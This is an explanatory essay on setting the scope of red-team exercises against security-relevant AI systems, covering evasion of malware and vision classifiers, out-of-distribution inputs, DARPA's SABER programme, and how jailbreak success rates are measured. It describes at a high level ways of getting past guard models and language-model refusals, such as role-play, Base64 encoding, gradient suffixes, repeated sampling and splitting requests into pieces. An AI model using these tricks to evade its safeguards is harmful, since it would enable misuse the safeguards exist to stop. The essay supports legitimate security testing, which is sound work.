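# Red-teaming scope for security-relevant AI systems, including inputs engineered to lie just outside the training distribution

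## What are security-relevant AI systems, and what does a red team do to them?

A security-relevant AI system is one whose errors an opponent can benefit from. A malware detector qualifies because the people who write malware want it to go undetected. A film recommender usually doesn't, because nobody gains when it suggests a film the viewer dislikes. A red team is a group with permission to attack a system as an opponent would and report what it finds. The scope of the exercise is the set of written limits on that work, including which system the team may attack and how success is measured. Whether the scope includes inputs unlike the training data matters a great deal, because an opponent chooses the inputs and has no reason to choose familiar ones. Slightly unfamiliar inputs are especially difficult to handle because they can cause errors without being unusual enough to raise an alarm.

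### Four kinds of system

A malware detector takes in a file, usually scores how malicious it appears, and returns a verdict. Some detectors rely on simple attributes such as header fields, which a malware author can quickly rewrite. Others use the program's control-flow graph, a map of the orders in which its instructions can run, which is harder to alter but slower to compute. Network-intrusion detectors do the same job on network traffic. In both cases, an attacker benefits when the detector misses something, and malicious samples are rare, making up between 0.01% and 2% of the data in realistic deployments.

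Surveillance systems and military target-recognition systems take in images, sometimes with radar or infrared data, and output labels with positions, such as a person at a fence or a tank at a tree line. A burglar benefits when the system fails to label him. An army benefits when enemy software misses its tanks, and also when the software labels a plywood decoy as a tank and the enemy wastes a missile on it.

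A biometric screening system compares a face, fingerprint or voice with a stored record and returns a match score. The error an attacker wants depends on how the system is used. An impostor wants a false match when a match opens a door, while a traveller on a watch list wants the system to miss a true match. A baggage screening system marks regions of an X-ray image for an officer to inspect, and a smuggler wants it to leave the contraband unmarked.

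A guard model is a classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs for misuse. It gives each text a label such as "allowed" or "blocked", often with a category of harm. A user who wants something the provider refuses to supply, such as working malware, benefits when the guard model fails to block it, and can easily disguise the request. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) lists role-play, fictional framing and requests written in Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits, among the tricks that have drawn forbidden output from commercial language models.

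An opponent can also sometimes benefit from false alarms, because operators who get enough of them make the system less sensitive or stop reading the alerts.

### How developers train and test a classifier

Nearly all these systems are built around a classifier, a function that turns an input into a score for each possible answer. The function contains adjustable numbers, from a few dozen to many billions. To train it, developers collect examples and label each with the right answer, such as "malware" or "not malware". The program scores a batch of examples, a formula called the loss function measures how far the scores are from the right answers, and the training algorithm changes each adjustable number slightly to reduce the loss. These steps repeat until the scores fit the examples.

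A good fit proves little by itself, because a large enough function can simply memorise its examples. Developers therefore set some of the data aside before training and measure errors on that portion, the held-out test. The reasoning behind the test is statistical. Suppose the training examples and the held-out examples are independent draws from one probability distribution P, the training distribution, and suppose future inputs will come from P too. The quantity that matters is then the chance of an error on a fresh draw:

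R = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ], with (x, y) drawn from P,

where x is an input, y the right answer and f(x) the classifier's answer. The share of errors among n held-out examples estimates R, with a standard error of √(R(1 − R)/n). If a classifier makes 100 errors on 10,000 held-out examples, the estimate is 1%, give or take about 0.1 percentage points.

That arithmetic is correct for inputs drawn from P, but attackers do not draw from P. An attacker who has found one malicious file that the detector passes can send it to every target. The error rate on the attacker's inputs is then 100%, while R is still 1%. P might produce such a file occasionally. If P would produce it rarely or never, the file is roughly what researchers call an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. A held-out test contains few or no OOD inputs, so its result provides almost no information about them.

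Spammers were exploiting this gap twenty years ago. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning filter could learn which innocent words to add to a spam message so that another filter would let it through. Researchers call this evasion, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained system but not the system itself. Tampering with the training data is a separate attack called poisoning.

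### Thresholds, false positives and AUROC

To turn scores into verdicts, somebody must set a threshold, the score at which the system flags an input. For example, a hypothetical detector might score 1,000 ordinary inputs and 10 hostile ones from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Ordinary inputs flagged | False-positive rate | Hostile inputs flagged | Hostile inputs missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
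| Threshold 0.5 | 50 | 5% | 8 | 2 | 94.9% |
| Threshold 0.8 | 10 | 1% | 5 | 5 | 98.5% |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 | 10 | 99.0% |

The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector wrongly flags. Raising the threshold cuts this rate from 5% to 1% but makes the detector miss three more attacks. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. It is a poor measure when attacks are rare, because the detector that flags nothing has the highest accuracy.

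A 5% false-positive rate may look tolerable in the table, where a reviewer opens about seven flagged items to find a hostile one. But if only 0.01% of inputs are hostile, a million inputs contain 100 hostile ones. At the lower threshold, the detector flags 80 of them along with 49,995 ordinary inputs, or about 625 false alarms for each hostile input caught. Few organisations could staff that review, so they would be under pressure to raise the threshold, which would let more hostile inputs through.

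Researchers often want a figure that does not depend on one threshold, and they usually choose AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a random hostile input gets a higher score than a random ordinary one. The table's inputs form 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 such pairs; if the hostile input has the higher score in 9,500 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For an OOD detector, which scores how unfamiliar an input is, the calculation uses OOD inputs instead of hostile ones. The measure's weakness is that it treats hostile inputs as randomly drawn, when an attacker can choose them. An AUROC of 0.95 is compatible with two misses in ten at the lower threshold, and an attacker who learns which two inputs are missed can send only those.

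### From war games to AI

According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was formally using the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for the side that modelled Soviet behaviour against a blue team representing the United States. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the colour to the Soviet Union, while *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a table-top game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Both accounts may be right if Americans coined the phrase but took the colours from the Prussian game.

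War games with a simulated enemy predate the term "red team", and some went badly. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review for the Pentagon, recounts the Japanese navy's rehearsal for Midway in May 1942. The presiding admiral overruled the umpires when their rulings hurt his own side. The exercise also exposed a weakness when someone asked about enemy carriers appearing on the flank of the Japanese carrier force, but the reply was vague and nobody made a plan. A month later, American carriers appeared there.

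Computer security adopted red teaming in the 1980s, when, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency used red teams to assess classified systems. The official US definition, in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reflects this history. It describes a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's" attack capabilities to improve the defence.

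Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's early work concentrated on traditional security flaws and on evasion attacks against classical machine-learning models. The term "red team" broadened after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A red team might now try to provoke a chatbot into hateful or false statements, as more than 2,000 volunteers tried to do at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users who trigger a failure by accident. For a malware detector or a baggage scanner, though, the older sense is the useful one, because people deliberately try to get past these systems.

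### Benchmarks and penetration tests

A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of inputs with a fixed rule, which makes them easy to compare. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks measure only kinds of harm that somebody has already defined. Red-teaming takes far more human effort and can find new kinds. *Reality Check* (2025) draws a similar contrast between static benchmarks and red-teaming, which can simulate real-world use. A red team also produces a list of attacks that worked, rather than a rate as a benchmark does. Each attack proves that a failure exists, but the list doesn't show how common failures are, and a team that finds no attacks may have tested a strong system or may have missed its weaknesses.

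In practice, red teaming overlaps with benchmarking because red teams reuse their attacks. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate collections of hostile prompts for language models. These collections are meant to provoke failures, whereas ordinary benchmarks measure knowledge or skill. But once a collection is published and no longer changes, it has the main weakness of a benchmark, which is that developers can train against it and attackers can switch to something it doesn't include.

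Penetration testing is closely related to red teaming. *Penetration Testing Versus Red Teaming* (2019), from the rulebook of the Saudi central bank (SAMA), compares the two more clearly than most sources. A penetration test thoroughly examines a predefined application or system, focusing on the controls that should keep intruders out, while a red-team exercise follows realistic routes into the organisation to test whether the defenders notice and respond. The US control text on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* page adds that a standard penetration test includes an analysis based on full knowledge of the system and is constrained by time, resources and skills.

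By that standard, much AI red-teaming is penetration testing of one component. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none reported the preparatory stages that cyber teams go through, such as agreeing terms beforehand or scanning for weaknesses. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Papers leave things out, so these counts are weak evidence of what teams do in practice, but omissions alone are unlikely to explain such a complete split.

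Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red-teaming and cybersecurity red-teaming should merge, because attackers take the easiest way in, whether or not it involves a model. Others want separate institutions for AI because, they say, its flaws differ in kind from software bugs. They have a point about repair, since a small code change often fixes a bug, while image classifiers remain vulnerable to manipulated images after more than a decade of research. But the case for merging is stronger when deciding what to attack. If a malware scanner skips files above a certain size, for example, an intruder can pad a file so that the classifier never examines it.

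### White-box and black-box access

With white-box access, an attacker can see a model's structure and the values of its adjustable numbers. The attacker can then compute gradients, which measure how much the score changes when each part of the input changes slightly, and use them to alter the input step by step in the most damaging direction. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the outputs, and so submits an input, reads the result and tries again. A system that returns its score reveals more than one that returns only its decision, because the attacker can see from a falling score that the last change helped. Testers call intermediate levels of access grey-box.

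(People also call neural networks "black boxes" because nobody fully understands how they reach their outputs. In that sense a model can stay a black box to a team with white-box access.)

Most commercial AI systems do not give outsiders the full access that gradient methods typically need, and Bullwinkel and colleagues find that simple tricks often work as well as those methods or better. They cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a machine-learning phishing detector. Their creators had cropped, masked or stretched company logos, which did not require gradients. A red team still can't safely assume that attackers have only black-box access, because anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect it.

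The testers' level of access is therefore a choice. The Defense Science Board called it a "control variable" and judged inside knowledge vital to the US Navy's long-running search for weaknesses in its own missile submarines. The choice affects what a result shows. A successful black-box attack shows that an outsider could do the same, while a successful white-box attack shows that the weakness exists but not whether an outsider would find it. A black-box team may fail only because its two weeks ran out, and a real attacker has no such deadline.

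## How is the scope of a red-team exercise set?

The owner of a system and the red team normally agree on the scope before testing starts, in a document that security testers call the rules of engagement. It covers the boundaries of the system, what the imagined attacker wants and knows, which inputs the team may use, how much time and money the team has, how to measure success, and who will hear about the results. Each limit helps keep the exercise affordable, safe or legal, but also rules out some attacks. A reader who sees only the results can easily mistake an untried attack for one that failed.

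### Where the system ends

In an exercise with the narrowest scope, the team tests only the model by submitting inputs and recording the outputs. A wider scope also includes the sensor that produces the inputs, the software around the model and the person who acts on its alerts. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a tabletop exercise in which the wider scope made a large difference.

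The imagined system was a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a military base. A computer-vision model looked for intruders, and an AI agent passed alerts to a single human operator and turned the operator's intentions into commands. A defending Blue team and an attacking Red team both used STPA-Sec, a method in which analysts start from the losses to avoid, such as a death or a leak of secrets, and work backwards to the unsafe actions that could cause those losses and the attacks that could trigger those actions. Blue knew the design, while Red had to infer it from the tasks any such system must perform.

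Red came up with 21 attacks. Blue had failed to anticipate 11 of them, and 10 succeeded at least partly. Three of the attacks were meant to stop the drones from raising an alert about an intruder. In one, the intruders dressed as friendly troops, which failed because Blue had planned to identify its own troops with AprilTags, printed markers that a camera can read. In another, the intruders wore adversarial patches, printed patterns designed to make a vision model err. The players couldn't determine the outcome in a tabletop exercise, so they referred it for practical testing. In the third, the intruders created something ambiguous in one place and entered at another, because the drones would leave their route to investigate anything ambiguous. Blue had no defence against this attack.

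The vision model made no mistake in that last attack, so testing the model alone would not have found it. The same goes for Red's plans to drain the drones' batteries and to overwhelm the operator with alerts from the whole swarm. People around a table judged the outcomes, so the 48% success rate doesn't show how often such attacks would work on a real base. The 11 surprises are better evidence, because they show what one competent group of defenders overlooked.

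For this reason, Majumdar and colleagues propose testing both the whole life of a system, from design to use, and the model itself. Both are necessary because a test with a wide scope can also miss flaws. For example, if a guard stops an intruder at the gate, the team never learns that the camera would have missed him.

### One red team or two

Once the boundary includes ordinary software, the team needs people who can attack that software. This is a practical reason to merge AI and cybersecurity red teams, as Sinha and colleagues argue should happen. The split they found in the literature suggests that the two kinds of team seldom combine their skills.

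Merging cyber and AI red teams would give the cyber teams knowledge of models and the AI teams well-tested habits. Cyber teams write rules of engagement, base their imagined attackers on intelligence about real ones, and share maintained tools. They also practise coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw and the affected suppliers agree when to fix it and when to publish. Sinha and colleagues give an example of poor coordination, in which researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI. OpenAI patched the flaw, but Google later released models that had it.

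Opponents of a merger want separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes for AI flaws. They argue that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues disagree. They acknowledge that many AI flaws have no known fix, but point out that cybersecurity has dealt with unfixable flaws for years. Examples include Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic across the internet and is insecure but too entrenched to replace. Engineers patch the known exploits and put other defences around the weak part. Sinha and colleagues add that components can be safe separately but unsafe together, so two separate teams could each approve their half of a system that fails as a whole.

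Sinha and colleagues' case for a merger is convincing for malware detectors and surveillance cameras, but weaker for harms with no intruder, such as a chatbot that worsens a user's depression. They recommend bringing in psychologists for those harms, and so concede that a cyber team with some AI training would not be enough.

### SABER's boundary and goals

DARPA, the US military's research agency, is building a mixed team of this kind under its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says testing has been "overly focused on the model" and lists other places to attack, including the surroundings, the sensors and the data links.

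DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), distinguishes attack vectors from AI attack effects. An attack vector is the method of attack, such as a printed patch, a break-in to a database or a radio signal that corrupts a sensor. An AI attack effect is an impact that lets the attacker manipulate the output of an AI-enabled system and so degrade or stop its operation. Bastian's (2025) presentation to bidders, which has the same title, combines the two in a matrix.

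| | Cyber or electronic-warfare vector | AI vector |
|---|---|---|
| **AI effect** | In scope: cyber or electronic-warfare attacks on AI-enabled systems | In scope: AI-informed attacks on AI-enabled systems |
| **Cyber or electronic-warfare effect** | Out of scope: traditional attacks | Out of scope: AI-assisted versions of traditional attacks |

For example, the team is allowed to break into a self-driving vehicle's computer and alter the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, so that the vehicle steers wrongly. It cannot take over the steering directly, even if the result would be the same. DARPA's reason is that the Pentagon already has established procedures for cybersecurity tests but lacks them for AI. The matrix therefore isolates the risk that AI adds. It does not measure the vehicle's total risk, because an enemy who can take over the steering more easily will do that instead.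 Someone has to combine the AI and cybersecurity results afterwards, or both tests may miss an attack that falls between them.

SABER plans two exercises, each a nine-month series of four experiments. In the first, a ground vehicle drives itself across rough terrain to a goal while the red team tries to lower its average speed. The vehicle is likely to carry cameras, thermal sensors, GPS, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). In the second, a drone with rotors flies reconnaissance or strike missions while the red team tries to make them fail. The drone will probably carry only optical and thermal sensors. Research contractors supply the attack tools, a government team carries out the attacks, and the developers provide the vehicle and the drone.

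Each exercise gives the attacker a single goal. That makes the results easy to measure, but real attackers may want other things. An enemy might prefer to send the vehicle to the wrong place at full speed, and average speed alone would be a poor measure of that. In the drone wargame, Blue and Red listed the same four kinds of loss, but Blue ranked loss of life first, while Red ranked the loss of sensitive information first. If only the defenders write the scope, it is likely to reflect their priorities.

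### Knowledge, access and permitted inputs

DARPA argues that most published attacks on AI relied on unrealistic access, often including the model's weights and complete control of each input. It calls the results a "large upper bound" on what such attacks could do in the field. The red team in DARPA's SABER program will get no passwords, pre-installed back doors or model weights in advance, and will have to obtain whatever access an attack requires.

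According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the exercises will vary how much the red team knows, comparing white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. The last presumably means that the team cannot see even the outputs. Comparing these levels shows how much secrecy protects the system. If the red team slows the vehicle as much without the weights as with them, keeping the weights secret is not protecting the vehicle.

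For unfamiliar data, the most important limit on scope is which inputs the red team may use. In the field, some limits are physical. A printed patch has to work as a moving vehicle's angle of view changes, in whatever light, weather and glare are present. The red team may also poison training data, but DARPA does not guarantee that the developers will train on it. These restrictions make a successful attack more credible.

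Other restrictions are only conventions. Suppose the rules for testing a malware detector allow the team only to change a few bytes in known malicious files. The team can find small-perturbation attacks, but it can't submit a program written from scratch to differ slightly from everything in the training data. A test on ordinary new files may not include such a program either. The web page for DARPA's *SABER* programme notes that much work on robustness has concentrated on natural shifts in data, such as those caused by a changing environment. An input engineered to lie just outside the training distribution is neither a natural shift nor a small change to a known input, so testers will probably miss such attacks unless the scope names them.

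### Time, money and SABER's effectiveness measure

Red-team exercises on generative AI have lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, according to a review in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Each SABER experiment is to last at least seven days. A short exercise favours attacks the team already knows, because inventing and testing a new one takes time.

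Who takes part matters as much as how many days the exercise lasts. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 US residents enrolled in an open online exercise in autumn 2024. The organisers then drew the team for an in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. If that team succeeded more often, the reason could be its skill rather than weaker systems.

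SABER includes time and money in its measure of success, which Bastian calls red-team effectiveness:

R = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C), with P = N/B.

B is the system's performance when nobody interferes, and N is its performance under attack. If a vehicle averages 10 metres a second normally and 6 under attack, P is 0.6. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, rescaled so that different attacks are comparable. The programme sets no fixed limit on computing power but counts its use in the measure. The weights θP, θT and θC express the importance of each factor and add up to 1. Low values of P, T and C are good for the attacker, so a higher R means a more effective red team.

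For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and P is 0.6, T is 0.4 and C is 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.45, and R is 1/0.45, or about 2.2.

An attack that almost stops the vehicle but is slow and expensive might have P at 0.1 and both T and C at 0.9. The sum is 0.5 and R is 2.0, so this attack gets a lower rating than the cheap one despite being far more damaging. If the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 instead, the order reverses, with the damaging attack at about 3.8 and the cheap one at about 1.9. A wealthy state might not care about the cost, while a small armed group might be unable to afford it. The weights therefore contain an assumption about who the attacker is, which readers can't see from R alone.

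Bastian's targets have a related problem, because the team could meet them without making the attack do more damage. The first experiment sets a baseline, and later ones should raise R by 10%, 20% and finally 40%. From a baseline of 2.2, a 40% rise requires the sum to fall from 0.45 to about 0.32. The team could achieve that by making the attack almost free and almost instant, without slowing the vehicle any further. That would be real progress for an attacker, but readers need P, T and C separately as well as R to see that the damage hasn't increased.

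Anyone using the formula should first correct an error in the drone exercise. Bastian defines N as performance under attack but lists the drone's N as its mission failure rate. Suppose an attack cuts the mission success rate from 90% to 18%. By the definition, P is 18/90, or 0.2. With the failure rate as N, P is 82/90, or about 0.91, and a more damaging attack would make the red team look less effective. Bastian almost certainly intends N to be the success rate under attack.

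SABER was still at an early stage in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. SABER is meant to find out how well laboratory attacks work on these vehicles in the field, but neither DARPA nor these contractors appeared to have published any exercise results by early December, so the answer remains unknown.

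### Comparing attack success rates

Most exercises use a simpler measure than SABER's, the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeed. Rates from different exercises often aren't comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a comparison is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each rate estimates its quantity accurately. Their examples are jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model comply with a harmful request, but the reasoning applies to any system.

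One study compared two jailbreaks on the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which adds a computed string of characters to a request, succeeded on 31% of requests. Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged but alters the settings that control how the model chooses its words, succeeded on 89%. The researchers sampled one response per request for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. For Generation Exploitation, they sampled 392 (eight at each of 49 settings) and chose the most promising. The study concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

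With so many tries, even a very weak attack usually succeeds at least once. If a request has a 1% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by giving Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests with no jailbreak and sampling 50 responses to each, at a setting that makes the output more random. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%. That study used a different judge, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' success may have come from repeated tries.

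The judge, a person or program that decides whether each attack succeeded, can also distort a comparison. Let α be the true success rate. If the judge recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes, the measured rate will on average be

t·α + f·(1 − α).

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems. On the first, the judge recognises 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, which gives 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, yet the second appears much safer. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, so testers need to check its errors on each system separately.

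Finally, the attacks have to aim at something harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected one set of "harmful" requests and found that it included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one in ten requests in the set's political activities category.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), the AI company Scale's account of a service it sells, includes a comparison that avoids some of these problems. Scale gave six models the same 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks. An open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of them, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16%. The gap is large enough that judge error is unlikely to explain all of it. But each test consisted of a single request, so the scope excluded a tactic that Oathout and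 colleagues say attackers use, which is to split a job into harmless-looking pieces.

They sensibly advise testers to write down what counts as a violation before testing begins, and to score the request before reading the response, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look suspicious. The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. A working scanner for security holes is a medium-level finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Refusing to answer a legitimate question also counts as a failure, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect result.

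### What 300 tests without a failure can show

Sometimes a team reports no successful attacks. What this shows depends on how the team chose its inputs. Suppose testers draw 300 inputs at random and independently from some source, and the system handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate on that source is p, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent tests is about 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely, so testers who see no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of tests.

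The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Suppose one file in 100,000 from the source has an unusual structure that the detector always misses. A test of 300 random files has about a 0.3% chance of including one, so it would almost certainly not reveal the flaw, yet an attacker who discovered the structure could get through every time. Testing 30,000 files would raise the chance only to about 26%. Testers who want to know about unusual files have to look for them deliberately.

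Deliberate attempts give no such percentage bound. A red team chooses each attack based on the last one, so its 300 attempts are not independent draws. If they all fail, the exercise shows that this team, with its particular skills, access and budget, did not find a way in. That is useful evidence if the team was good and had enough time.

Even a valid bound of 1% may provide limited assurance if an attacker can keep submitting inputs. If each input has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is about 95%. The scope therefore needs to state how many attempts the imagined attacker gets.

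### How instructions steer what red teamers find

The wording of the team's instructions can narrow the scope further, sometimes unintentionally. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and identified thirteen ways the instructions differed. Some were little more than "make the AI behave badly", while others named one area of risk and listed its subcategories. The instructions for two exercises that supposedly tested the same system for the same harm could have almost nothing in common.

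To measure the effect, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each into nine versions, covering three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version only named the harm, the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest asked for step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin. A language model then wrote 100 attacks for each of the 45 versions and refined them with a standard automated method. The researchers tried each attack on five target models, making 22,500 attempts in total, and used another model to judge the responses. After they discarded faulty responses, 20,812 results remained.

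| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Description of the harm: broad / intermediate / narrow | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Worked examples: with / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: with / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The average results for the harm description hide opposite patterns across types of harm. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, success rates fell as the description became narrower. For psychological harm, the narrowest description worked best, succeeding 22.7% of the time. This may be because models have stronger safeguards on some specific subjects. On GLM-5.2, one of the targets, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, but versions that specified loss of life or ricin succeeded only about 5% of the time. A team that used only the narrow instructions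 would have found just over a third as many failures as a team that used the broad ones, and might have called the model safe.

The evidence is stronger for some factors than for others. Feffer and colleagues experimentally varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions. Those sets differed in many other respects, and five is too few to isolate the effects of examples and definitions, even with thousands of attacks. Language models also played the red teamers, and people might respond differently. Repeating the experiment with a more capable model, first as attacker and then as target, produced the same main patterns.

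Feffer and colleagues write that instructions "strongly shape" outcomes, which slightly overstates their effect, since the four features in the table explained only about 6% of the variation. The choice of harm mattered more. Changing it typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. They are still right that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed." A team told to modify known malware will report on modified malware, however skilled it is. Readers of the report need the instructions to know that the team's task was limited in this way, but some organisations withhold them to prevent misuse and others never mention them.

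### Rules of engagement and disclosure

The rules of engagement also set out the obligations of the system's owner and the testers. Sinha and colleagues recommend that the owner define the goals, give good-faith testers reasonable legal protection and let them publish flaws after a grace period. They recommend that testers stay within the agreed limits and report what they find through the agreed channels. They also note that the usage policies of leading AI providers often fail to protect good-faith research, so an outside tester who finds a flaw may have a reason not to report it.

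Safety limits are necessary, but they restrict what a red team can find. An owner may forbid attacks on a live system because a mistake could shut down an airport checkpoint. The team then works on a copy without queues or tired officers, so it can't find failures that depend on them. SABER partly addresses this by testing in the field and including a human "on-the-loop", who supervises the system. It measures success by the damage to that person's decisions as well as to the machine. The exercises will also vary how stealthy the attacks are, which matters because a supervisor may notice a crude attack and step in.

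Disclosure determines who can act on a finding. SABER's red team will give feedback to the developers of the vehicle and the drone, but making their systems more robust is outside the programme's scope. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication in advance. This secrecy is reasonable for attacks on weapons that may soon be in use, but it could leave another organisation that uses the same vision model unaware of the weakness.

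## What do laws, standards and official guides ask testers to cover?

A law may require some tests in a red-team exercise, and an official guide may recommend others. In early December 2026, few binding rules required anyone to attack a security-relevant AI system, and most of the detailed advice was voluntary. Several of the documents cover both unfamiliar and hostile inputs, but usually under separate headings, so it may be unclear where an input that is both belongs.

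### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, and most of its duties fall on "high-risk" systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone systems count as high-risk in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration, and others count because they are part of regulated products. A face-recognition system that checks travellers against a watch list would probably qualify, but a malware detector on an office network probably would not.

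Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. Unfamiliar inputs that arise without an attacker, such as a camera system's first heavy snow, fit this description, although the paragraph does not mention distribution shift. Paragraph 5 covers attacks by outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

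That phrase does not limit the size of the change or require the attacker to start from a known input. A malicious program written from scratch to differ slightly from the training data should therefore count. But the article calls such inputs "adversarial examples or model evasion", and many researchers use "adversarial examples" only for small-perturbation attacks. A provider could argue that testing for those is enough, especially since the article requires countermeasures only "where appropriate".

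Article 15 also does not specify how to measure any of this, and requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in the provisions and a mismatch between the legal terms and those used in machine-learning research. They read both robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. If they are right, paragraphs 4 and 5 differ mainly in the cause of the disruption, and a provider could not avoid both by arguing that an input was too unusual to be an attack but too deliberate to be a fault.

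Providers do not have to comply with Article 15 yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU then postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force by late July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

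Article 55 has applied since August 2025. It requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. ComplexDiscovery reported that the EU's AI Office would still get its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026. Article 55 is more explicit than Article 15 about attacking the model, but it does not specify which inputs to try, so a test made up of well-known jailbreaks and a search for entirely new ones both count as adversarial testing.

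The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, such as an army's target-recognition software. If the supplier also sells the software to the police, the exclusion does not cover the police's use.

### US military rules and the bills in Congress

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version, binds the department's own organisations and covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It requires testers to show that these weapons work as expected in realistic operating environments against "adaptive adversaries". The directive does not mention training data, but an adversary who adapts is likely to try things the developers have not seen.

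The National Academies addressed the same pairing in a 2023 study, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*. The Air Force had asked the Academies to examine whether its test centre could assess AI-enabled systems under operational conditions and against realistic threats. DARPA's SABER exercises are a later attempt to run such tests in the field.

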